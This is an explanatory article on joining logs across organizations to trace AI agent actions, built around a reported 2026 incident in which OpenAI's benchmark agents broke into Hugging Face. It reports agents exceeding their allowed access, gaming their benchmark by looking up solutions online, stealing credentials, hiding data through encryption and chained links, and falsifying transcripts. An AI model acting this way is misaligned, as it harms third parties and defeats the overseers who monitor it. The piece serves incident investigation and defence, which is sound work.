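# Tracing actions across AI systems run by different organizations

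## What it takes to follow an action from one organization to the next

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or calling other services. Many of those services belong to other organizations. Each operator (the organization that runs a system or service) keeps its own records of what that system or service did, and those records normally cover only its own machines. Tracing an action across organizations means joining these records so that someone can work back from an effect, such as a payment or a deleted file, to the instruction that caused it.

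The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, gives an idea of the scale. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The review holds that people should be able to trace every consequential action back to the human who delegated it, meaning the person who let the agent act on their authority but kept some of the responsibility. The action should also stay within what that person delegated, and people should be able to contest it afterwards. The review found that few documented deployments reliably achieve all of this from end to end.

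### A wrong court record

Suppose an employer's hiring agent asks a screening company's AI to rank the applicants for a job. The screening AI searches for an applicant's criminal records by name and date of birth, using a records company's tool server (a service that offers functions for agents to call). The tool server queries a court-data service's API, an interface through which one program requests data from another. The API returns a conviction that belongs to a different person with the same name and birth date. The screening AI ranks the applicant last, and the hiring agent sends a rejection.

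Google described a hiring process much like this one when it presented its Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for exchanges between agents. In SiliconANGLE's (2025) account, a manager's agent contacts AI systems at staffing firms, and another agent helps with background checks, which may mean contacting yet another platform. The error is realistic too. HR Dive reported that Robert Stewart of the University of Maryland and a co-author compared the official state records of 101 people in New Jersey with private background checks on them. More than half had at least one false positive, a charge that was not theirs, according to Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*. About 90% had at least one false negative, a charge that the check missed.

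After the rejection, the four operators would normally hold something like the following.

| Operator | What it would have logged | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Its request to the screening company, the ranking that came back, the rejection message | The criminal-records search and the companies behind it |
| Screening company | The employer's account, the applicant's file, its AI's inputs and outputs, the search it sent and the conviction it received | Where the records company found the conviction; what the employer did with the ranking |
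| Records company | The screening company's account, the name and birth date, its query to the court-data API and the answer | The employer, the job and the ranking |
| Court-data service | The records company's access key, the query, the case it returned | Who wanted the case, and what for |

None of the four can see the whole path, and none has information, such as a fingerprint, that would show that the conviction belongs to someone else.

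The applicant has an interest in a joined record. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the responses to such harms into stopping the harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it in future. Somebody would have to find the wrong entry before the applicant loses the next job because of it too, and compensation depends on which company was at fault. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the case of one organization's agent delegating a task to another's, after which the two organizations disagree about whether anyone authorized a harmful action. The problem also affects regulators. The company that uses an AI system often has the legal duty to manage its risks, but, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, its suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. Investigators also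 want to learn from accidents, which is harder when each party investigates only its own part, as OpenAI and Hugging Face at first did in July 2026.

### Logs, spans and traces

A log is a list of entries, usually in order of time, that a program writes about its own work. Engineers who run large systems need more structure than that, because one request may set off work on thousands of machines. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google provided it. The basic unit is the span, which records the start and end of one operation. Each span has its own identifier and carries the identifier of its parent, the span of the operation that called it. All the spans that belong to one original request also share an identifier, and together they form a trace. A program can rebuild the trace as a tree by attaching each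 span to its parent, with the span that has no parent as the root.

In the hiring example, the employer's request would be the root. The ranking would be below it, then the records search, then the query to the court-data API. A sequence like this, in which each operation directly calls the next, is a call chain.

A typical span holds less information than an investigator would like. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the documentation of a widely used open-source toolkit, shows a sample span from a web server that records the start and end times, the caller's network address, the kind of request, the path requested and a status. The address identifies only the immediate caller. The status shows whether the operation ended in an error, but returning the wrong person's conviction doesn't count as one if the server otherwise works normally, so all four operators' traces of the applicant's rejection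 could be free of errors.

Google built Dapper mainly to find slow or faulty services. It recorded only a fraction of requests, since one in thousands was enough for many common uses, and for privacy and security it left out the content of the calls by default. A trace of the applicant's rejection would therefore probably not exist, and if it did, it would not contain the conviction. Dapper's coverage would also be hard to reproduce across four separate companies, which have no communication library in common. At Google, nearly all communication between programs ran through one shared framework, so the team could cover almost everything by adding tracing to a few common libraries.

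A trust boundary is the point where a request passes from systems one organization controls to systems it does not control. The example has three. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that each organizational boundary brings proprietary restrictions, unequal information and gaps in documentation. Some researchers use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can no longer see its own supply chain, and *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) applies the term to AI systems made of many parties' components. The horizon can lie inside what looks like a single system. If the screening company built its AI on another firm's model, both firms may have added standing instructions to it, and *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organization can see only the instructions it wrote. Neither firm could tell whether a bias came from its own instructions,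 the other firm's, or the two together.

A join key is a value in two parties' records that shows both records describe the same event, such as a search number that both the screening company and the records company wrote down. A provenance record states what something was made from, what activity produced it, and who was responsible. For the ranking, it would list the applicant's file and the conviction as inputs, the screening AI's run as the activity, and the screening company as the responsible party.

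### What the order of events can show

Once the records lie side by side, an investigator has to put the events in order, and clocks are a poor guide because no two companies' clocks agree exactly. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that needs no clocks. He wrote *a* → *b* for "*a* happened before *b*" and took the smallest relation that meets three conditions:

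1. If *a* and *b* are events in the same process and *a* comes first, then *a* → *b*.
2. If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is the receipt of that message, then *a* → *b*.
3. If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. By these rules, the court-data service's answer happened before the rejection, because a chain of messages and internal steps leads from the answer to the rejection. Suppose the court-data service corrects its entry an hour after answering the query, and the hiring agent sends the rejection an hour after that. The correction came first by the clock, but no chain of messages links the two events in either direction, so they are concurrent and the correction cannot have influenced the rejection.

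Lamport also showed how to number events so that if *a* → *b*, then *a* has the lower number. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between events and stamps the current value on every message. A process that receives a message sets its counter higher than the stamp. But a lower number alone does not show that any path led from one event to the other.

Lamport explains *a* → *b* as meaning that *a* could causally affect *b*, not that it did. The applicant's employment history and the job description also reached the screening AI before the ranking, so they have the same relation to the rejection as the conviction does. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately excludes succession in time from the links it recognizes between an agent's steps. In its scheme, whether a step depended on an input is a question of what would have happened without that input,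 which a log of what did happen cannot settle. The screening company could test this by rerunning the ranking without the conviction, probably several times, since a language model's output can vary between runs. To do so, it must have kept the inputs and still have the same version of the model. Asking the AI for its reasons is no substitute for this test. The paper classes such self-reports as the weakest kind of link, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions.

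### Three ways to link records

Operators can pass an identifier along while the work is going on. The first system creates an identifier for the request and sends it with each call, usually in a header of the web request. Every later system records the identifier and sends it on. Cole and Shkuro report in *Mastering Distributed Tracing* that virtually all industrial tracing systems work this way. The identifiers that travel with a request are called its trace context. In OpenTelemetry, they include one for the whole trace and one for the calling span, so the receiver can attach its own spans in the right place. With access to all four logs, an investigator could search for one identifier and rebuild the applicant's case.

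The method is accurate, but every participant has to adapt its software and forward the identifiers it receives. If the screening company drops the employer's identifier and starts a new one, the employer's log and the court-data service's log will share no identifier, even if the other companies trace carefully among themselves. Fonseca, Freedman and Porter argued that following a task across administrative domains is not fundamentally difficult once the identifiers travel with it, and they built their system, X-Trace, into several working network services. This answers the technical question, but not why the screening company should carry an identifier for the employer's benefit.

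In a less demanding arrangement, each operator records its handovers with its immediate neighbours: who sent the request, who received the next one, when, and under what reference number. The number can differ at each boundary. An investigator takes the employer's order number to the screening company, gets the number of the records search there, and takes that to the records company. This works only if each operator can also connect what came in with what went out. If the screening company logs "ranking order 812 received" in one system and "search 5530 sent" in another, with nothing linking the two, the trail ends there even though both entries are correct.

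*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a log entry for calls between agents that combines handover records with a passed identifier. The entry lists the calling agent, the receiving agent, the task, the permissions, the time, the outcome and an identifier for the whole workflow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends names specific enough to tell running copies of an agent apart, since a screening company may run many identical copies at once. Even with entries like these, the investigator needs each operator's cooperation in turn, and one refusal is enough to stop the search.

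If nobody prepared the systems for tracing, an investigator can still search the existing logs afterwards for entries that agree in time, name, network address or content. Sigelman and colleagues note that statistical methods of this kind are easier to apply to existing systems but need more data to become accurate. Cole and Shkuro add that these methods have particular trouble when many things happen at once. The match is easy if the records company ran only one search that minute, but if it ran hundreds and the clocks are a few seconds apart, many entries fit. Engineers can help by writing down which fields link an application's events, but somebody has to do this for every application in the chain.

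Records can also match in large numbers without matching correctly. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (2026) examines files in which a vendor had linked 2.29 million voter records from five US states to 7.68 million mobile advertising identifiers. It found that 24% of the identifiers were linked to voter records that had ten or more of them. One possible reason is that some identifiers were matched to a household instead of a person. The wrong conviction in the hiring example comes from the same sort of linking. Records were joined by name and birth date, and two people shared both. Stewart, quoted in HR Dive, blames errors in background checks partly on "imperfect data aggregation techniques that rely on names and birth dates".

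### Hashes and signatures

Linked records are of little use in a dispute if one party could have altered its own. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of agent-tracing systems and found no mention of protection against later changes to the traces, so a reader has to trust whoever holds the trace. Most remedies build on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from data so that, in practice, any change to the data produces a different value. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

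In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents of different organizations, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so a checking program can detect an edit or a deletion in the middle of the log. The organization signs each entry with its own key, and the signature covers the agent's identity, the model and the time. Unless someone has stolen the key, this ties the agent to the action in the log.

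Neither a signature nor a hash chain guarantees that an entry is true. The records company could sign the wrong conviction, and the signature would still be valid. An operator can also cut the latest entries from a hash chain without breaking any link between those that remain. And because the organization holds the signing key, it could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore calls for a record that a neutral third party can verify without trusting either operator. This requires someone outside to have kept an earlier hash for comparison.

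## How OpenAI and Hugging Face found they were investigating the same incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI later concluded in its technical report that they had searched for the solutions online instead of solving the tasks as intended. At first, Hugging Face had detected an intruder but couldn't tell who was running it, while OpenAI had seen agents misbehaving on its own machines without knowing that they had reached Hugging Face.

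### Who held the records

The evidence lay with at least four parties.

| Record holder | What it had | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning; logs of its internal servers; security alerts | Whether Hugging Face had noticed an intruder, and which credentials it had replaced |
| Hugging Face | Logs from its data-processing machines and its API | Who ran the agents, and on which model |
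| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | Logs of the commands that the agents ran in the customer's sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) | Where the commands came from, and why |
| "Organization 1", a file-storage service that OpenAI does not name | One user's account, in which the agents kept credentials, code and copied data | What the agents did with the files elsewhere |

Modal stated that the agents had used a customer's application, which ran code for anyone on the internet who submitted it, and had not compromised Modal's platform. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, describes whoever set up the application only as an unknown third party. Fortune (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face named Modal in the accounts they published in late July, and that Reuters was the first to report Modal's involvement.

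The table does not list every record holder. According to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, OpenAI counted four accounts at four public services, besides Hugging Face, that the agents had entered with exposed credentials. The agents used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and only read from the other two.

### From disclosure to match

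OpenAI had some warning before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported a scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, the internal server they were supposed to fetch software packages from. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

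Three days later, Hugging Face made the intrusion public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had got into its production systems and taken several credentials, the keys and tokens that programs use to log in. It had replaced those credentials and informed law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the agents, but thought it could be either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download.

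OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI's own servers held the rest of the evidence, but nothing in the exchange gave either company a reason to look there.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual calls involving the identities and permissions that Artifactory used. Staff connected the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. OpenAI writes that nothing at the time pointed to Hugging Face. Investigators found that an earlier run had used a file stored at Organization 1, and the file led them to the storage account. They preserved the account's contents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files.

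They then asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, as companies normally do when they find another company's keys. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It also reported finding the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account during its investigation. OpenAI learned from this reply that it was responsible, and it announced its models' involvement the next day. Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which he compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

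This account of the match comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR (2026), the nonprofit that examined the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation, did not set out to check OpenAI's own report. Hugging Face's published reconstruction isn't a fully independent check either, because OpenAI contributed to it (Fortune, 2026). Still, Hugging Face has had the chance to dispute the account, and the exchange does not make OpenAI look good.

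### Why these values worked as join keys

An access credential is usually a long random string, so two investigators are very unlikely to find the same one by chance. OpenAI had recorded finding the credential among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had listed the same credential as taken by an intruder. Together, these records suggest that OpenAI's agents were the intruder.

OpenAI says the two matching credentials made it "possible" that the incidents were the same, and its caution is justified. Agents had picked up 14 other Hugging Face credentials from a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. Hugging Face had also begun replacing secrets as a precaution, so a replaced credential was not necessarily a stolen one. The match therefore depended on what Hugging Face knew about those two credentials, as well as on the fact that they no longer worked.

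The hostname linked the intrusion to OpenAI because it named a server there, whereas the credentials issued by Hugging Face could be traced only to Hugging Face, the victim. But outsiders may not recognize the name of a company's internal server. Even if they do, only OpenAI's transcripts and logs could show whether its own agents were responsible or someone had broken into OpenAI and was working through its server.

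The storage account was useful because both investigations had led to it, OpenAI's from a file used in its own evaluation and Hugging Face's from the intrusion. The shared account alone would be weak evidence, since the agents had found the login in a public archive of leaked text and someone else could have done the same. But the agents used the account from 9 to 13 July, the same five days that Hugging Face's reconstruction covers. An unrelated intruder would also have had to take the same two credentials and leave behind the name of an OpenAI server.

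Without these values, OpenAI would probably have found the connection eventually, because the agents' transcripts recorded what they were doing at Hugging Face, but it is hard to say when. OpenAI had known of the break-in since 17 July and had held the transcripts throughout, yet it had not made the connection. If its staff had deleted the files at Organization 1 before preserving them, they would have lost the credentials that prompted the call. Without the hostname, Hugging Face would have had to search among every company and individual able to run a capable model.

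The two companies could also have compared times. OpenAI's table of events shows that a Hugging Face machine first returned internal data to the agents at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and Hugging Face could have looked for a matching request. Comparing timestamps is a good way to confirm a suspected match, but OpenAI would first have had to suspect its own agents and approach Hugging Face with the times. Without that suspicion, it is a poor way to find a match among all the companies on the internet.

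### How Hugging Face rebuilt the agents' actions

Hugging Face could answer OpenAI's question on 20 July because it had already worked out which credentials the intruder had touched. It published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a week after the match, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of the method. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox on Modal. They worked out which shell commands (text instructions to a computer) the entries corresponded to, then matched these against the logs of Hugging Face's own API and data-processing machines.

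The staff recovered about 17,600 actions in this way and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The earliest is from 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the latest from 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show how uneven the activity was:

| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
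| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

These figures are a minimum because Hugging Face recovered only some of the sandbox's logs. It was lucky to get any, since the sandbox belonged to neither company. Without them, Hugging Face would have had only its own side of each exchange. Hugging Face's staff had already joined records across one trust boundary, between the sandbox and the platform, before OpenAI called about the credentials.

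Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had split their data into pieces and encrypted it. A search for a known credential would therefore miss copies in the logs. According to noze, a simple scan found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after reproducing the agents' encryption key. A join key has to be readable on both sides before anyone can match it.

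Hugging Face had its own AI agents do most of this work. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the affected credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from going to another company.

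According to noze's summary of the timeline, several layers of monitoring produced warnings during the attack, but nobody combined them while the agents were active. Joining records can also be difficult within a single company.

### What Hugging Face corrected

Dubach tracked the edits that Hugging Face made to its timeline after publication, including one about the length of the incident. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure for only about two and a half of them. To search old logs, an investigator at another company needs to know which period applies to which systems.

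On 30 July Hugging Face corrected its description of the other parties, clarifying that neither the maintainers of ExploitGym nor their infrastructure had any part in running OpenAI's test. The outside sandbox was labeled "CyberGym", the name of a related benchmark, but an unknown third party had set it up, and it had a function that the original CyberGym software lacks. Anyone who relied on the label to identify who was responsible could have blamed the wrong people.

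In the same edit, Hugging Face softened its description of the five customer datasets the agents had accessed. It had called them answer keys for the tests, but now says only that their names and files suggest a connection to the benchmark challenges and solutions.

OpenAI's August report still differs from Hugging Face's timeline on when the agents began running commands on the outside sandbox. In Hugging Face's timeline, as noze relates it, they were doing so with full administrator rights by 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI says code first ran there at 08:30 and puts the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. Hugging Face worked from the sandbox's own logs and may have seen commands that OpenAI missed, or the two companies may have counted different events. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion that this was one incident, but it would matter in a dispute over who could have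 stopped the agents, and when.

### What outsiders found in September

In September outside researchers found traces of agent activity that neither company had mentioned in its public account. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the work of Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. His evidence indicates that by 13 May OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and were using them to send the company oddly formatted files. He and other researchers thought the agents were testing the network for a way in. They found no sign that the agents succeeded, and neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that this probing was part of the July incident.

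OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had already disclosed the event of 13 May. OpenAI's report partly supports this. It says that an agent used one exposed token, belonging to a Hugging Face user, to look for a missing file that day, but it mentions no files sent to Hugging Face on that date. Its table of key events dates the first write to a Hugging Face repository to 26 May and calls this "the earliest confirmed file written to an external platform". If Wiedermann-Moeller is right, agents were sending files 13 days earlier. OpenAI may not have counted those uploads as files written to a platform, or it may not have known about them when it wrote the report. OpenAI told Reuters that it had since privately notified Hugging Face of the activity he flagged.

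The attribution to OpenAI also relied on a different kind of evidence from the July match. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, judged that the account hijacking and probing fitted the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than a shared credential, because another group's agents could act in the same way. OpenAI's reply strengthens the attribution, since the company did not deny that its agents were active on Hugging Face that day.

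Another group started from public links. In Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, Alex Forman, Mishka Kharlov, Will Tom and their co-authors say that three of them learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their startup's product in June. While looking into this, they found several series of shortened web links, in which each link led to a fragment of code and the identifier of the next link. One series, once decoded, contained a program that scanned Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's internal Artifactory server. As in July, a reference to that server tied the material to OpenAI.

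The group then decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code and data. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched the findings of its own investigation and described them as duplicates. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but it had not known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months. Outsiders could put the fragments in order by using identifiers that the agents had created to reassemble their own code.

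In other cases, outsiders made the connection before OpenAI did. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realized its AI was behind malicious activity at RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective had found it. Even when OpenAI's records contain everything needed to identify an incident, nobody can use them to do so until they know what to search for.

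### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion when OpenAI called on 20 July. Both companies had open investigations and staff who could look up a credential the same day. The agents' last recovered action at Hugging Face had taken place a week before the call.

The breach of an Australian government portal for Medicare data took much longer to become known. An OpenAI agent broke into the portal in June 2026, but the Australian government learned of this only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

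Even a perfect join key in the portal's logs would have made no difference unless someone on one side had a reason to compare records. If the affected organization sees nothing unusual, it depends on the agent's operator to recognize the incident and report it. Evidence can also be lost during a delay of about three months, because many organizations delete old logs on a schedule. After reviewing the findings about May, Hegel called on AI companies to release more data when their agents affect other organizations' systems. Dubach recommends that anyone running such tests have a tested way to contact an affected third party.

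### Would a trace identifier have helped?

In July, Hugging Face almost certainly could not have used trace identifiers to find OpenAI within minutes. OpenAI had tried to prevent its agents from reaching the internet at all, so it had no reason to add such identifiers to their outgoing requests.

The agents' route also made tracing harder, because they sent requests through services that other people had built for other purposes, with no reason to make them pass on an identifier. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents often didn't call the compromised machines directly. OpenAI describes how they left commands in a public Hugging Face dataset, which a program on those machines checked every five seconds. A conventional trace would show each check as a Hugging Face machine reading Hugging Face data. It would not show the agent's command as the check's parent, because no direct call connected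 the two. The agents also left messages for one another on OpenAI's package server, and a trace would not link the sender's action to the reader's there either.

An identifier would not have told Hugging Face whom to contact, either. Trace identifiers are normally random numbers, so finding the owner of one takes a directory or a message to every likely company. The agents could also have removed or replaced the identifier. The credentials, the hostname and the storage account would have been harder to remove or replace, because the agents needed them to do their work.

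Sharing such values sooner might have helped more. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July included no list that OpenAI could have checked against its own files. Hugging Face could hardly have published working credentials, but it could have published cryptographic hashes of them. A long random credential is practically impossible to recover from its hash, but anyone who already holds the credential can compute the hash and check for a match. OpenAI's agents had been posting Hugging Face credentials on its package server since 10 July, so a search there might have found a match before the alert of 19 July.

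The activity in May is a partial exception. OpenAI had not meant the agent that searched Hugging Face on 13 May to use someone else's token, but it had deliberately given the agent internet access through its WebCache service. OpenAI could have had WebCache label each request with an identifier for the run and a contact address. If Hugging Face had kept those labels in its logs, its staff would have known whom to ask about a strange request in May without having to recognize a hostname.

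## Tracing AI agents that influence each other through shared storage

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face by leaving messages on OpenAI's package server. One agent wrote a message, and others read it minutes or hours later. Because each agent made its own request to the server, no parent link or shared identifier connects the write span to the read spans.

This server is a shared environment, a place that several systems read and write. Wikis, file stores and even markets can also be shared environments. To trace influence through one, an investigator has to find out which system wrote an entry, which systems read it, and whether they then acted differently.

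### The write-read graph

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, built a small case with a complete log. They gave each of four AI agents an arithmetic task and a store for intermediate results, without mentioning that the agents shared the store or that other agents existed. Agents 0 and 2 each held half of one calculation. Each could work out the digit sum of one number, and the final answer was the product of the two sums. Agents 1 and 3 had separate problems that they could solve alone. In one run, the agents wrote and read as follows:

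| Time (UTC) | Agent | Operation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:24:14 | 0 | writes C_B | 34 |
| 21:24:15 | 1 | writes eighth_term | 52 |
| 21:24:17 | 2 | writes C_A | 39 |
| 21:24:20 | 3 | writes eighth_term | 77, replacing 52 |
| 21:24:53 | 1 | reads eighth_term | 77 |
| 21:24:58 | 3 | reads eighth_term | 77 |
| 21:25:28 | 0 | reads C_A | 39 |
| 21:25:34 | 2 | reads C_B | 34 |

An investigator can turn such a log into a write-read graph. Let *w* = (*a*, *k*, *t*) mean that agent *a* wrote to key *k* at time *t*, and let *r* = (*b*, *k*′, *t*′) mean that agent *b* read key *k*′ at time *t*′. The graph has an edge from *w* to *r* if three conditions hold:

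1. *k* = *k*′, so both operations concern the same key.
2. *t* < *t*′, so the write came first.
3. Nobody wrote to *k* between *t* and *t*′, so *b* received what *a* had written.

The graph also has an edge from each operation to the same agent's next operation. An agent is downstream of a write if a path leads from that write to one of the agent's operations. Influence can therefore pass through several agents, such as when one agent reads an instruction and then writes a new one for another.

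*SPARSE* (2024), a system for investigating attacks on computers, applies the first two conditions to programs and files. In the example, those two conditions alone would link agent 1's value of 52 to agent 3's read, although agent 3 had already overwritten that value. With the third condition, the edges between different agents run from agent 2 to agent 0, from agent 0 to agent 2, and from agent 3 to agent 1.

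The nodes have to be operations because agents 0 and 2 read from each other. With one node per agent, the graph would contain a cycle and wouldn't show the order of events. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) describes the same problem with a program that both reads and writes a file. The paper solves it by adding a new version of the program or file to the graph whenever information flows into it.

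These rules are close to Lamport's, with a write in place of sending a message and a read in place of receiving it. As with Lamport's rules, a path shows only that a write could have affected a later action. The graph has the same kind of edge whether an agent uses the value it reads or rejects it. Agents 0 and 2 used each other's values and submitted 1326, which neither could have calculated alone. Agent 1 read agent 3's 77, noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted its own answer, 52.

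### How METR and Redwood Research traced the message board

OpenAI's agents produced a far larger and messier record. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had told one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they did it.

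OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the part of the package server's cache that the agents used as their main message board. The agents posted by creating directories whose names were the messages. Most entries were fragments of files that the agents had split to fit the length limit. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, and they estimate that the unclassified entries would bring the total to over 70,000.

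Any agent could post under any name, so the name on an entry did not reliably identify its writer. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, but by the end of that day only 19 identities had done so, on 429 messages. An investigator still has to find out which agent held the key used to sign each of those messages.

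The investigators therefore turned to the agents' transcripts to establish authorship. Their first large set contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI later searched for every transcript from the relevant ExploitGym runs that mentioned the message board's location, which brought the total to about 1,300. Searching by location doesn't require knowing in advance what the agents were doing there, so it can also find an agent that only supplied a tool or an idea.

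To check how complete this larger set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and searched for their authors. They found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases. In six more they found the likely agent but not the action, often because part of the transcript was missing. One message had no identifiable author. They concluded that agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of only 100 messages, the true share from these agents could be as low as about 95%, even though 99 messages had a confirmed or likely author.

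#### Putting the actions in order

A write-read graph needs times, and the transcripts gave only an approximate start and end for each agent. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They then estimated the times in between by counting steps. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:10 at step 240, the estimate for step 220 is 10:05. In general, for a step *i* between steps *p* and *q* with known times:

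*t*(*i*) = *t*(*p*) + (*i* − *p*) / (*q* − *p*) × (*t*(*q*) − *t*(*p*))

They tested this by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test could use only times that had others nearby. An estimate could be hours off where known times are sparse, and the worst error in the test was about nine hours.

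That is accurate enough to show that one agent found a stolen credential hours before another used it. It is less useful for quick exchanges, such as when one agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. About a tenth of the test estimates were off by a minute or more, so the estimated times alone might not show whether a reply came before the deadline.

#### Matching writes to reads

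Wijk and colleagues then had an AI model read the transcripts in long sections and pick out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read in each. A message counted as read only if the agent did more than see it. The model also scored each read message from 1 to 5 by how much it had changed the agent's behaviour. Identifiers in the messages then linked the writer's transcript to the reader's.

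The resulting database had about 110,000 messages, well above the number on the board. The investigators think most of the excess came from failed attempts to post, and some from duplicates. The copy of the board is better for counting messages, but the transcripts are better for studying who responded to whom, because the copy has no record of agents reading messages.

The investigators followed assignments through the transcripts and found that one agent had acted as a coordinator for much of the board. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 (30%) had received an assignment that originated with this coordinator, whether or not they carried it out. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 17% and 48%.

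About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, so a transcript alone does not prove what an agent did. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications. Independent records help verify a transcript. If a transcript shows an agent posting a message, the message should also be on the board, and a request to Hugging Face should appear in Hugging Face's logs.

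Another weakness of the analysis was that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, because there was too much text for three people to read. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the work because it used about $400,000 worth of computing, and because OpenAI held the transcripts and could redact the published report.

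### When the graph shows too much

If investigators treat everything an agent has read as a cause of everything it does afterwards, long-running agents soon appear to depend on almost everyone. Researchers who trace computer intrusions call this dependency explosion. *HADES* (2024) describes it in long-running programs, where each input is assumed to cause all later outputs. In an example from *HOLMES* (2018), a web server under attack writes to its error log, and an unrelated program later reads that log. A graph of these events connects the program to the attack, although the attacker had no control over the program.

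OpenAI's message board was especially prone to this. The messages were directory names, so an agent that listed the board's contents received thousands of them at once. By the evening of 9 July, a single listing was 14 megabytes. Drawing an edge from every message in a listing would connect each new reader to nearly every earlier writer. Wijk and colleagues avoided most of these edges by counting only the reads that an agent had acted on, but they had to rely on a model to judge what counted as acting.

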